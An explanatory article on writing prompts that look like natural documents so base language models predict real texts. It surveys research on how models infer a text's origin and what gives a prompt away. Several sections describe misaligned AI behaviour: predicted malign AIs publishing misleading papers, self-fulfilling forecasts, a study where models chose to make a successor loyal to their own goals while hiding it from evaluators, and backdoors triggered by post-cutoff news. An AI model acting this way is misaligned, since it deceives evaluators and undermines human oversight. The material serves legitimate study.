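# Disguising prompts as natural documents for predictive language models

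## How does a language model use a prompt as evidence about where a text came from?

Disguising a prompt as a natural document means writing a language model's input to look like a text that already existed, such as a newspaper article, a letter, or the minutes of a meeting. People do this when they want a forecast of what some document would contain rather than an assistant's reply. The disguise matters because a predictive language model draws on everything in the prompt, including features the writer never meant as information. If a prompt looks like a query to a machine, the model may produce the sort of text that usually follows such queries.

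### Prediction and conditioning

Predictive language models come from pretraining. A developer gathers a huge body of text, cuts it into tokens (words or fragments of words) and adjusts the model to put high probability on each token that actually came next, given the tokens before it. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a run over 20 trillion tokens. Most of the text isn't labelled with who wrote it or why. Those facts strongly affect what comes next, so training favours models that infer them from the wording, because they predict better.

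The sentence "A train left Leeds at 7.40 on Tuesday morning with 212 people on board" could come from a news report, a short story or an exam paper. In a news report, the next sentence would probably describe a derailment. In a short story, it might introduce a woman in the third carriage who has told nobody where she is going. In an exam paper, a second train would leave York at 8.05, and the candidate would have to work out where the two meet. Each continuation is a good prediction for only one of these kinds of document. A headline above the sentence would almost certainly mean it came from a news report, and "(4 marks)" after it would almost certainly mean it came from an exam paper.

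A model serves as a predictor when someone uses it only for its estimate of which text comes next. Prompting a predictor means conditioning it. The user supplies some text as if somebody had observed it, and takes the model's prediction of what follows. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a prompt as a question about what would have come after these tokens if they had been in the training set. These counterfactual worlds exist in the model's expectations, so a false statement in a prompt can change the prediction without changing anything else.

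Hubinger and colleagues build on an earlier research problem, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", in which Christiano and co-authors imagined a predictor trained on camera footage from a vault that holds a diamond. The predictor forecasts what the camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and props a screen in front of the lens, the forecast can look the same as if the diamond were still there. Hubinger and colleagues argue that pretraining gives a language model essentially the same task. The model's "camera" is the whole process that turned the world into training data: people write things, some of the writing reaches the internet, a crawler collects part of that, developers filter what was collected, and a tokenizer splits the remaining text into tokens.

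On this account, any text depends on hidden facts such as its author, date, venue and purpose. The model infers which hidden facts most likely produced the prompt, then uses them to predict the next words. For example, it has to estimate when the prompt was written, because its training text comes in no strict chronological order.

When a model infers the cause of an observation in its prompt, it may infer one the user did not intend. Suppose a prompt reports that Evan Hubinger, the paper's first author, has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him may infer that he moved for family reasons and predict the rest of the text accordingly. If the model's training data covered him well, it would include the fact that he grew up in the Bay Area, and the model might infer that an earthquake was the more likely cause.

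A prompt can provide evidence of its origin but cannot establish it, because a user can condition the model only on things the camera could have recorded, never directly on the facts behind them. The paper calls this kind of conditioning an "observation conditional". Typing "New York Times" at the top of a page is weaker than conditioning on the article having appeared at the newspaper's own web address. Even an address stored alongside the training text is only another observation, which someone could have faked or mislabelled.

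### The odds that a text is natural

For anyone writing prompts, one contrast among possible origins matters more than the rest. Either the text is a natural document, or it comes from a machine context, meaning that somebody wrote it to query a model or that a model produced it. Bayes' rule gives the effect of evidence on the odds between the two:

odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

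The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the text is under one hypothesis than under the other. Say the odds start at 20 to 1 in favour of a natural document, and the prompt ends with a request for "a detailed answer in under 200 words", a phrase 60 times as common in machine contexts. The new odds are 20 × 1/60, or 1 to 3, so the probability of a natural document drops from about 95% to 25%. Both inputs are invented, and nobody has a table of the real values, but the example shows how a single cue (a feature more common in machine contexts than in natural documents) can reverse odds that strongly favoured a natural document. A long prompt contains many pieces of evidence, and combining them is harder.

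The 25% then feeds into the prediction as a weight:

P(next | prompt) = P(natural | prompt) × P(next | prompt, natural) + P(machine | prompt) × P(next | prompt, machine)

For an exact Bayesian reasoner, sampling text from this average is equivalent to first drawing an origin with those weights, then continuing the text from that origin. In the example, about one continuation in four would read like the rest of a document, and the other three would read like part of an exchange with a machine. Better odds make the second kind rarer, but even at 10 to 1 in favor of a document, it would appear in one of every eleven samples on average. The harm depends on how much the two kinds of continuation differ. A recipe may come out much the same either way, but a private diary probably would not.

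The proposal is to make the prompt look like an ordinary document that existed before anyone queried the model, so that a natural origin remains the most probable explanation for the text. If that succeeds, the model should continue the text as its supposed author would have, or in line with how the events it describes would have unfolded.

None of this requires a model to carry out the arithmetic literally, and nobody has shown that one does. Hubinger and colleagues present the hidden states and the backward inference as a conceptual picture. They also list rival accounts of how a pretrained model might work inside, from a loose collection of heuristics to a deceptive agent seeking power. They think one of these accounts, that the model simulates only a single author at a time, is implausible, at least for larger models. What people write depends on their surroundings, so predicting the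 writing takes some model of the surroundings too, though probably a coarse one for anything distant, since extra detail improves accuracy less and less. (Their full scheme separately requires the model to treat its camera as a fixed physical process.) Prompt writers need only a weaker claim than any of these, and one that experiments can check, which is that features of a prompt shift the continuation in roughly the direction Bayes' rule would give.

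### Base models and tuned models

The account fits base models best. *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models for reasoning, describes the usual training stages. Pretraining comes first and sometimes ends with midtraining, which uses a smaller, more specialised body of text. A model with only this training is a base model. Post-training then turns it into a tuned model, which follows instructions or acts as an assistant. During instruction tuning, developers pair a user's instruction with a target response and wrap both in a chat template, the fixed markers (role labels, special tokens) that frame a conversation. They count only the model's errors on the response.

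Instruction tuning does not reward the model for predicting what users write, so any sense it has of which prompts are likely is left over from pretraining. Reinforcement learning, which often comes next, optimises for something other than prediction, and Hubinger and colleagues leave open whether a model still counts as a predictor after it. The chat template also makes prompts harder to disguise. A user can paste a perfect forgery of a 1950s letter into a chat window, but the markers around it occur almost exclusively in conversations with machines. Yet most recent measurements of whether models recognise artificial contexts come from tuned models, typically ones judging whether they are being tested, so applying the results to base models requires extrapolation, sometimes a lot of it.

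*The Assistant Axis* (2026) examines how much of the assistant persona is already present in the base versions of two models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers found a direction in the tuned versions' internal activity that corresponds to the persona, then pushed the base versions along the same direction while they completed passages of self-description. The completions tended to describe helpful types of people, and the association with being an AI seems to have come later, in post-training. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants human continuations from a base model, but the result may not hold for base models with more chat in their training data.

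### What goes into today's base models

Developers still publish base models in 2026. NVIDIA has released a 550-billion-parameter one with Nemotron 3 Ultra, Alibaba's Qwen team offers Qwen3.5-9B-Base, and Arcee AI has released two from a single training run. But "base" no longer means that a model was trained only on text that people happened to write.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the most exact figures. After the main pretraining stage, the base model goes through midtraining on 100 billion tokens, made up as follows:

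| Material in the midtraining mix | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Web pages and PDFs | 32.5% |
| Code, about half of it synthetic | 20.0% |
| Synthetic mathematics | 19.2% |
| Synthetic question-and-answer sets | 13.9% |
| Reasoning traces from other models | 8.3% |
| Instruction data | 6.1% |

More than half of the mix is synthetic. A hundred billion tokens is small compared with a whole pretraining run, but these tokens come late in training, and the Olmo team cites findings that memorisation is strongest near the end.

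The team also showed how little it can take to change what a base model predicts. They trained on instruction data with a chat template's special tokens left in, and the model began to emit those tokens when it answered benchmark questions. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring procedure could no longer parse the answers. With ordinary text in place of the special tokens, the score was 46.02, so the team attributes the drop to the sudden introduction of unfamiliar tokens rather than to the chat layout. For the final model, they removed the template and joined the messages with blank lines. This stopped the model from emitting the tokens, but it also means that the model learned from some assistant conversations as plain text, with no marker to set them apart.

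Developers keep doing this because it raises benchmark scores. Adding instruction data and reasoning traces raised the Olmo base model's average from 48.8 to 50.7 before any post-training. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes a pretraining corpus that also includes synthetic data in the style of instruction tuning, along with question sets modelled on the training portions of public benchmarks. In one trial, such question sets raised a related base model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 30.8 to 41.9.

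Some base models are also trained on chat markers. Qwen describes Qwen3.5-9B-Base, released in February 2026, as pre-trained only, but says on the same page that it trained the model's chat control tokens to make later fine-tuning more efficient. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that several recent coding models, including GLM-5 and Qwen3-Coder-Next, went further, with a midtraining stage of hundreds of billions of tokens of long, agentic data, which prepares a model to work through tasks with tools.

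Some developers also remove machine-generated text from their training data. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes filters that strip mass-produced, templated pages from the web portion of a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens, though the same recipe adds agentic data in midtraining. A talk published by AI Engineer (2026) describes a stricter recipe for MAI-Thinking-1, which uses no synthetic data and filters other models' outputs from the web scrapes. Adding chat transcripts to the training data should raise the model's starting odds that a text comes from a machine context, and filtering them out should lower those odds.

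*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) compares base models from two periods: Pythia, whose corpus dates from before assistant transcripts were common, and OLMo 2, whose corpus contains them. The researchers expected OLMo 2 to have picked up the vocabulary of denial that chatbots use when they report on themselves. It had not, and its use of that vocabulary stayed flat across four trillion tokens of training. This is one narrow behaviour, and a model could learn to recognise chat transcripts without producing chatbot denials unprompted. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that whatever is in the corpus will show up in the continuations.

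Someone who wants a large modern predictor trained on as little instruction data as possible has few options. The clearest is Trinity-Large-TrueBase, a snapshot of Arcee AI's 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large taken after 10 trillion of the run's 17 trillion tokens. In *Trinity Large*, the post announcing the release, Arcee AI writes, "Most 'base' releases have some instruction data baked in." TrueBase has none, because the company wanted researchers to see what a model of this size learns from the data alone. The model card, *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, adds that the snapshot also precedes learning-rate annealing, the late phase in which developers shrink the training steps. VentureBeat notes that instruction data typically enters in the later phases of pretraining, which TrueBase never reached. TrueBase's context window of 8,192 tokens limits the length of any found document.

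A training mix without instruction data can still contain machine-written text. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 20-trillion-token mix for which the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens. About 6.5 trillion of those are rephrased web text, including some web pages turned into question-and-answer pairs. TrueBase saw only part of the mix, but the early phase drew on the same kinds of material as the later ones. By a strict definition, a good deal of what TrueBase learned from therefore counts as machine context. Much of it presumably still reads like web pages, and a prompt that resembles it would tend to get more web page. The question-and-answer pairs are more awkward for a prompt writer, because they make it more likely that the model will follow a bare question at the end of a prompt with a tidy answer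 that reads as model-written.

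## What goes wrong when a predictor infers that it is being prompted?

A predictor that infers its prompt comes from a machine context must still infer which one. Someone may have typed the text into a query box, a language model may have written it, or it may come from a published collection of prompts, and the likely next words differ in each case. Other failures begin when the predictor infers that the text may be ordinary writing about events that never happened. Hubinger and colleagues work through all of these failures, mostly by reasoning about models stronger than the ones they could test, and regard most of them as nuisances. They worry more about a predictor that starts predicting some other AI, or one whose forecasts bring about the events they forecast.

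### A longer prompt

Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, reports an example from Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI. When someone asks GPT-3, the company's main language model at the time, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model may well respond with more requests, such as to explain climate change or the big bang to a six-year-old. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Leike said the model is "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage." A web page containing one such request could easily be a list of them, so the continuation is a reasonable prediction, but it's no use to the person asking.

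The same thing can happen with a much more elaborate prompt. Suppose a user types the front page of a newspaper dated next March and stops where the lead story should begin. If the most likely explanation is that someone wrote the page to get a forecast from a model, the text to predict is whatever that person would have typed next. That might be a second headline, or a note about how long the article should be.

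A predictor that infers it is being prompted can go wrong even if it only predicts what would appear on the internet. People publish their prompts, so the prompt may be most likely to appear in a database of prompts, followed by the next entry.

### The model as its own author

A predictor may also infer that it wrote the text itself. In ordinary sampling, the software adds each token the model produces to the prompt, so after a page or two most of the text the model conditions on is its own output. If that output differs from human writing in ways the model can detect, each new sentence adds evidence that the model wrote it.

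Once the model is the author, any output counts as a correct prediction. The usual measure of how far a forecast q falls short of the true distribution p is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

The divergence between the model's forecast q and the true distribution p is zero only when the two match. If a journalist is writing the text, p depends on the journalist, and most forecasts are wrong. If the model is writing it, p is whatever the model outputs, so p equals q and the divergence is zero for every q. Forecasting a sonnet would be as accurate as forecasting a page of commas. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that it becomes very hard to guarantee anything about what a model predicting its own output would write.

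GPT-3 sometimes did something close to this, but it identified the wrong model. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling* (2022) reports observations from janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI alignment startup Conjecture. GPT-3 tended to get stuck and repeat itself. Its training data included online discussions of GPT-2, an older model with the same tendency, and those discussions included looping samples. When GPT-3 began to loop, the preceding text therefore resembled GPT-2's output, and GPT-3 sometimes went on to say that a language model had written it. In one case, it was generating documentation for Loom, janus's tool for choosing among alternative continuations, when the text broke down into a column of "and"s. The next line announced an essay on how to use GPT-2.

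This was quite a good inference, because looping was evidence of a language model, and GPT-2 was the looping model people had written about by then.

### What developers have fixed

Hubinger and colleagues think neither failure is specific to safety. A model that only extends prompts, or that treats anything it writes as correct, is useless for nearly every purpose, so developers have to deal with the problem whether or not they care about risk.

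In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI attributes some of GPT-3's problems to its training, which taught it to predict the next word of internet text rather than perform the user's task. OpenAI tuned the model on human demonstrations and human rankings of its outputs, and called the result InstructGPT. Raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They still preferred InstructGPT when GPT-3's prompts came with a prefix meant to put it in an instruction-following mode. OpenAI made the tuned models the default for its customers.

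This fixed the moon-landing problem by changing how the model responds to requests. InstructGPT explains the moon landing because raters rewarded explanations. Nobody trained it to treat a forged front page as an observation and predict the article that would have followed. The commercial pressure that Hubinger and colleagues were counting on has therefore produced good assistants, but that doesn't automatically help someone who wants a predictor.

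### Fiction, and characters who notice

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of the title "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which would suit both a serious prompt and an April Fools' Day post. (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.) No such textbook exists, so a predictor that assumes the text was written in the present has good reason to expect the joke and give the user a parody, perhaps a convincing one.

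Dates in the future may have a similar effect. The researchers gave text-davinci-002, a tuned GPT-3.5 model, newspaper excerpts and asked it to judge whether they were authentic. It often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date. But its judgments were erratic. It might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snowy weather in New York in July. The researchers say only that they "weakly believe" GPT-3.5 treats text about the future as fiction.

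Inconsistencies are also evidence of fiction. A video with subtle violations of physics probably comes from an animated film. Janus described a similar case in text, a Victorian story in which GPT-3 mistakenly had a character take out a cell phone. GPT-3 then had to continue a story in which Victorians own cell phones, and authors who write such stories are usually writing about a dream, a time-slip or a simulation. So the characters began to discuss the inconsistencies in their world and wonder whether it was real.

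Hubinger and colleagues worry that this problem could arise even if the predictor makes no mistake. Suppose a company makes decisions by having a model predict interviews with a successful chief executive, such as Bill Gates. After enough questions about one firm's logistics, the predicted Gates might work out that somebody is using his answers to run a business, and that he is probably in a simulation. Some real people believe they are in a simulation, so the belief alone does no harm. It becomes a problem if the predicted Gates acts on it, for example by trying to influence whoever is running the simulation, when the real Gates would have kept answering questions. A predictor might avoid this by predicting people who overlook the evidence, but simulated people who can't notice oddities are less accurate copies of the real ones.

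The paper classifies all of these problems as minor challenges. It predicts that adding more observations that specify what the user wants will solve the fiction problem in particular.

### Reports from GPT-4's base model

OpenAI gave only selected researchers access to the base model behind GPT-4. In *Impressions from base GPT-4* (2023), a LessWrong discussion thread, janus described it as much less forgiving than its predecessors. If a prompt contained a flaw that the story didn't explain, the model tended not to continue normally. janus quotes another user who recalled that the GPT-3.5 base model would work such flaws into a more surreal narrative. The GPT-4 model fairly often followed a patch of incoherent text with a rebuke to the user for letting it generate gibberish, and then ended the document. It also produced what janus called "ominous warnings", for instance that the reader was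 playing with cursed technology that understood itself.

The model was also good at identifying who had written a prompt, though it made some consistent mistakes. It attributed everything janus had contributed to, including chat logs, to LessWrong, and it usually dated the text to 2020 or 2021. Janus conceded that the LessWrong attribution might not be a mistake, because if one of those chat logs had reached the training data, the crawler would have found it on LessWrong. The writer gwern replied that all this would make sense if the model had sharper priors and inferred more from each detail of a prompt, including details the user didn't mean to include.

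It's hard to know how much weight to give these accounts. Janus was still waiting for OpenAI's permission to share any outputs, and had used the model in depth for open-ended writing only twice. They had also steered the text by repeatedly choosing among continuations, typically four of 100 tokens each. A thousand-token passage built that way is one of 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible paths, so a slight preference for interesting branches can produce text the model would rarely write on its own. Janus said their choices often favored traits likely to grow into self-awareness, though in their first long session they had probably steered away from any suggestion that a GPT model was the author. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that its most striking sample, a Harry Potter pastiche about self-aware characters in an enchanted book, is a "rigged demo".

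The anecdotes show that base models can produce this kind of text, but not how often they do. They also can't show whether a model has recognized its situation or is only following a genre. The internet has plenty of stories about haunted machines, and a model continuing one would produce the same warnings whether or not anything in it represented its actual situation.

### An AI author

In a clearer example, Hubinger and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 only the heading "The future of AI" and set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a model always take the most probable token. It wrote five bland paragraphs about jobs, misuse and the importance of staying informed. When they added "This article was written by" at the end of the essay, the model completed the sentence with "an AI writer". They infer that, by that point, the model put most of its probability on an AI author. When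 they put the same words straight after the heading, the model completed them with "[Sophia]" instead. Either the essay had come to look machine-written, or a byline so late in an article is a sign of an AI author.

The researchers got this sample on their first attempt, so selection is less of a concern than with janus's samples. But text-davinci-002 had been tuned, which may have made it more likely to call itself an AI. The researchers could reproduce the sample on the same day but not later, even at zero temperature, so the model had presumably changed.

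They call the result "very concerning", even though the essay itself was dull. They reason that text by humans, even unusual humans, is probably fairly safe to predict, but that nobody can say the same of text by AIs. AIs write a growing share of the text on the internet, which raises the prior probability that any document has an AI author. A prompt that implies unusually good work raises that probability further. Some of the AIs that a model could predict would have bad aims, so a user who asks for a research paper might receive the model's prediction of what such an AI would publish to mislead its readers.

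For this to matter, the predictor only has to represent the possibility that a malign AI exists. It doesn't have to be especially capable or to have read anything by one. Hubinger and colleagues compare such a predictor to a human researcher doing their best to act exactly as a malign superintelligence would. Following that researcher's advice would be unwise, even though they have only human abilities.

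Commercial pressure does little to stop a model from predicting the output of other AIs. If a moon-landing prompt produces more prompts, the failure is obvious and customers complain. But an article by a predicted AI may be fluent, relevant and better than what a human would have written, so the developer has no reason to look for a fault. Hubinger and colleagues therefore treat the prediction of other AIs as a safety problem, while they think developers will have to stop models from mistaking observations for prompts regardless.

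### What an AI role changes

The argument depends on models having expectations about how AIs behave. *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (Turner, 2025) suggests that models learn these expectations from what people write, and that a model that learns to predict blog posts about badly behaved AIs becomes more likely to behave badly. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner said the idea was still "pretty hypothetical".

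In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this on four base models with 6.9 billion parameters, which differed in what their training data contained about AI. In each question, they told the model that it was an AI, described a situation, such as designing its own successor, and offered two actions. One action was misaligned, such as making the successor loyal to the model's own goals while hiding this from evaluators. They generated extra training documents, about 1% of the training tokens, based on the situations in one set of questions, and did not use a second set when generating them.

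| Training data | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Random choice would pick the misaligned action half the time, so 45% doesn't show a firm expectation that AIs misbehave. The differences between the rows are more informative. All four models were given the same role, but their predictions for it depended heavily on the documents about AIs in their training data. The evidence is weakest for an effect from the added documents about misaligned AIs, which made no difference on the held-out questions. However, adding such documents only near the end of training raised the held-out figure to at least 60%.

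Every base model in the experiment was playing an AI, so the table doesn't show the effect of the role itself. Tice and colleagues came closer to measuring that effect when they added "You are an AI assistant" to the instructions for tuned models. In the tuned version of the model trained on ordinary text, this raised misaligned choices from 35% to 41%, and from 29% to 39% on the held-out questions. It made almost no difference to the model trained on little text about AI. In Meta's Llama-2 7B, the same sentence lowered the figure from 44% to 30%, perhaps because Meta had trained the model to behave well as an assistant.

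An AI role can change the prediction, and the direction depends on the model's training. That gives someone forging a document a reason to leave the role out, even if the AI would be harmless. These results may not fully extend to forged documents, because the models were small, they chose between two printed options, and the prompt stated the role outright. A predictor that gives some probability to a machine context because of a stray phrase in a forged letter may change its prediction much less.

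### Predictions that make themselves true

A prediction can fulfil itself in a different way, by affecting events. If a predictor infers that somebody is querying it, it can also infer that somebody will read its answer and perhaps act on it, so the world it is predicting includes its own answer.

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that forecasts share prices for people who trade on its forecasts. If it predicts a fall, they sell, and the price falls. If it had predicted a rise, they might have bought, and the price might have risen. If f(p) is the outcome that follows when people see prediction p, a self-consistent prediction is a fixed point, where f(p) = p. There may be several fixed points, and since each would come true if predicted, accuracy doesn't determine which one the model predicts.

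Training doesn't determine whether a model will reason like this. Its predictions never influenced the historical text it learned from, so it gained nothing by either considering or ignoring their effects. Hubinger and colleagues present the danger as one plausible way for a model to generalise, and they have no example of a model doing it.

If it did happen, the search for accuracy would favour outcomes that are stable and easy to forecast, and dead people are easier to predict than living ones. Readers might refuse to act on a forecast that looked terrible, but that would favour fixed points that merely look good to them. Refusal can also fail when people act separately. If shareholders see a forecast that the price will fall, each does better by selling, even though all of them would prefer it to rise.

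One remedy is to ask about a world in which nobody reads the prediction. The paper considers a prompt saying that people agreed to ignore the model's output if a random number generator told them to, and that it did. This removes the prediction's direct influence, but other predictors in that world may still anticipate what the model would have said, and people may act on those predictors' forecasts. The paper therefore suggests that the predicted world should contain no powerful AI systems at all. Setting the document in the past is one way to arrange that, provided the model treats the date as real and doesn't steer the story towards the history it learned in training.

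## Which features give a prompt away?

A predictor can infer a machine context only from the text it is given, so avoiding these failures requires knowing which features of a prompt to change. A cue can be strong even if it is rare in both machine contexts and natural documents. Suppose the placeholder "[COMPANY NAME]" appears in one prompt in 200 and in one published press release in 100,000. Finding it would multiply the odds of a machine context by 500.

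Many of the experiments ask a tuned model what it is reading. A base model completing a document is not asked, so its inferences show only in the continuation. Chat formatting is the main feature that several groups have tested directly on base models.

### Role labels and chat templates

The speaker labels "User" and "Assistant" can give a prompt away, because plays and interview transcripts rarely use that pair. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers traditionally used a dialogue between a user and an assistant to turn a base model into a rudimentary assistant. They sometimes put a few sample conversations first, then let the model complete the assistant's turn. The format makes a helpful reply the most probable continuation.

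A 2024 LessWrong post, *base llms refuse too*, tested whether a base model in this role also refuses requests as an assistant would. The researchers gave three base models 100 harmful instructions, formatted as chats, and counted the completions that opened with phrases such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". The base models refused 48% of the time on average, compared with 90% for their tuned counterparts. Two of the three were trained after ChatGPT's release and might have learned to refuse from its transcripts. The third, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained earlier but still refused about half the requests, though more bluntly, and often by saying it didn't know how to help.

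In the comments, a reader reported trying the same thing on Pythia 12B, whose training data also predates most assistant transcripts. With only the labels "User" and "Assistant", it refused 13% of harmful requests. When the prompt opened by describing a chat between a curious user and a helpful, polite AI assistant, it refused all of them. The reader added that Pythia often produced nonsense and that many of the refusals were incompetent, so this is weak evidence about refusals. But the model and the labels were nearly the same both times, and the two-sentence description made most of the difference. Another commenter noted that a base model would probably predict less scrupulous behavior from a character described as a "henchman".

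In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) also tested base models without a template. They gave six models 500 competition math questions, either bare or inside one of two templates, and had another model judge whether each response answered the question or continued the text. A template that introduced "a conversation between User and Assistant" made the Llama and DeepSeek models answer more often. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered bare questions least often of the six, and Liu and colleagues call it "a nearly pure base model".

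The Qwen2.5 base models answered every bare question. Liu and colleagues suspect that the developers trained them on questions and answers joined as plain text, and *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) likewise attributes the models' ability to follow instructions to synthetic pretraining data. Deleting the role labels achieves little with a model like this, because it responds as an assistant even when given only a question.

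The special tokens in a chat template have less predictable effects. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that they made Qwen3-1.7B-Base produce gibberish. Newer base models can handle them better. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) reports a test of whether eight base models could call software tools when given the chat templates of their tuned counterparts. Six scored zero. The two Qwen3.5 models produced valid calls, which fits Qwen's statement that it trained the chat control tokens during pretraining. A special token may therefore be meaningless to one base model and almost conclusive evidence of a machine context to another.

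Removing the chat template from a tuned model doesn't turn it back into a base model. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) compared eight pairs of base and tuned models, none larger than 9 billion parameters, on prompts that invited them to describe themselves. Disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" appeared in 12% of the base models' responses. The tuned models produced them in 53% of theirs with the template and 36% without it, so most of the difference from the base models remained.

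The template also affected responses to prompts that didn't ask about the model. Maczan gave the models open-ended prompts, including "There is no user request. Generate." and scored each response from 0 to 2 for how strongly it referred to the model itself. The average was 0.04 for the base models, 0.09 for the tuned models without a template and 0.63 with one. On ordinary factual questions, the score was close to zero in all three conditions. A template may therefore harm a forged diary much more than a forged encyclopedia entry.

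With a base model, the writer can use the document's own labels instead of assistant labels. In an example from *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), the prompt is a Reddit thread with a title, an opening post and replies under their writers' usernames. It contains no instruction and ends with the username of the person whose comment the researchers want the model to write. In a chat product, the user usually can't remove the template.

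### Dates

A date can make a document look false in two ways. The text may contain something that didn't exist yet, like the cell phone in janus's Victorian story, or the date may be later than anything in the model's training data. A careful writer can remove anachronisms, but a late date is harder to avoid because someone who wants a forecast often needs a document from the future.

In the newspaper tests described earlier, Hubinger and colleagues found that text-davinci-002 treated dates after 2022 as suspect even when nothing else in the article pointed to a particular year. Besides the July snow, it accepted a report of the Democrats' success in the midterm elections dated to an odd-numbered year, when the United States holds no midterms. The model seems to have reacted mainly to the year itself. After these tests, the researchers also dropped an example from their paper in which adding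 a future date had seemed to improve the output, because they no longer thought the effect was clearly real.

Hubinger and colleagues' best guess was that models of that period mostly predicted what someone writing today would put in an article that claimed to come from the future, rather than predicting the future itself. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for its own present even when told to write from a later date. A base model might treat future dates as natural if it expected later text to be added to its training data, but it trains on no documents from after the data ends.

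*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 paper by Price and co-authors, *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, as showing that language models reliably distinguish information from before and after their training cutoff. The concern was that a model could behave well in testing and switch to harmful behaviour once it saw news from after its training. A forged article may therefore seem to come from the future because of the events it reports, even if it has no date.

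Real dates can also make a model suspicious. Storyboard18 reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025, the day before its release. Its pretraining data ended in 2024, and the model repeatedly insisted that the year was still 2024. According to dig.watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, it accused him of trickery and accepted the date only once it had internet access.

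Internet access didn't always stop a model from suspecting that a prompt was fake. The blog post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) quotes Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning from February 2026, when the model could search the web. When asked who led the US Department of War, it found real news stories dated 2026 and wrote that they suggested "alternate reality or satire". For another question, it concluded that the search results were "almost certainly simulated" and that it was being tested. The prompt stated the current date correctly, but the model treated this as further evidence of a test. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable, so the suspicion mainly wasted time.

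Gemini may have inferred that it was being tested because of its later training, and a base model is less likely to arrive at that explanation. But a date that matches nothing in the training data is a problem for a base model too. The obvious alternative explanation would be that the document is fiction.

Another experiment found that dates hardly mattered. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked tuned models whether a human or an AI had supplied a text's wording, and which had supplied its ideas. In 190 documents that contained dates, they changed every year to 2026. On each question, the three strongest models they tested this way changed at most four of their 190 verdicts, no more than when the researchers reran the same prompt. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a weaker model, changed 29 of its verdicts about the ideas from human to AI.

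An early date might help to hide machine-written text. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it predated language models. On texts in which a model had written up or edited a person's ideas, it judged the wording correctly 80% of the time overall, but only 35% of the time when it made this argument. The date may not have caused the errors, though, because the model may have relied on it when there was little other evidence.

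### Requests that serve the asker

People write documents for readers who share much of their knowledge. The secretary of a flood committee won't explain in the minutes which river the committee looks after, and probably won't rank the five most likely places for next winter's breach, with a probability for each. Someone using a predictor to forecast the breach wants that list and is tempted to have the chairman ask for it. The text then stops just before the information the user lacks, as queries very often do, though a natural document could end there too.

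Some genres contain questions that would look suspicious elsewhere. An insurer's survey might rank the weak points of an embankment, and an exam paper can ask almost anything. A writer can therefore make a request less suspicious by choosing a document in which someone would have a reason to ask it. This takes more thought than deleting a label, and some requests fit no suitable document. High-stakes tasks and overly tidy settings can also make a prompt look suspicious.

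Hubinger and colleagues gave text-davinci-003, another tuned GPT-3.5 model, a title describing exactly what the user wants, "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model wrote an essay that began by saying that, unfortunately, there was no single solution. They report that davinci, a GPT-3 base model, also seemed to treat a full solution as unlikely in such a document. When they added "ARC Technical Report" to the title (ARC is the Alignment Research Center), text-davinci-003 instead wrote an introduction announcing a full solution.

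The first essay was a reasonable prediction even if the model hadn't detected a query, because people who publish under such titles rarely have the solution. Adding the name made the promise of a solution more believable, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the second essay was the model's best attempt or just a prediction of what someone claiming success would write.

### Formatting written for a machine

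To make instructions easier for a model to follow, people who write prompts put pasted text between rows of hash marks, number their instructions, set a word limit, ask for the answer in a particular format and call the people involved Person A and Person B. A colleague wouldn't need most of this, since they would know who the people were and roughly how long a reply should be. Forms, exam papers and software manuals have similar features, so how strongly they suggest a prompt depends on the document. A numbered list is a stronger cue in a love letter than in a safety manual, where such lists are common.

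Layout alone can change a base model's output drastically. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five math benchmarks, with bare questions and with different templates. The model averaged 38.2 with the bare questions, but 0.0 with a machine-style template that asks for the reasoning and the answer inside separate tags.

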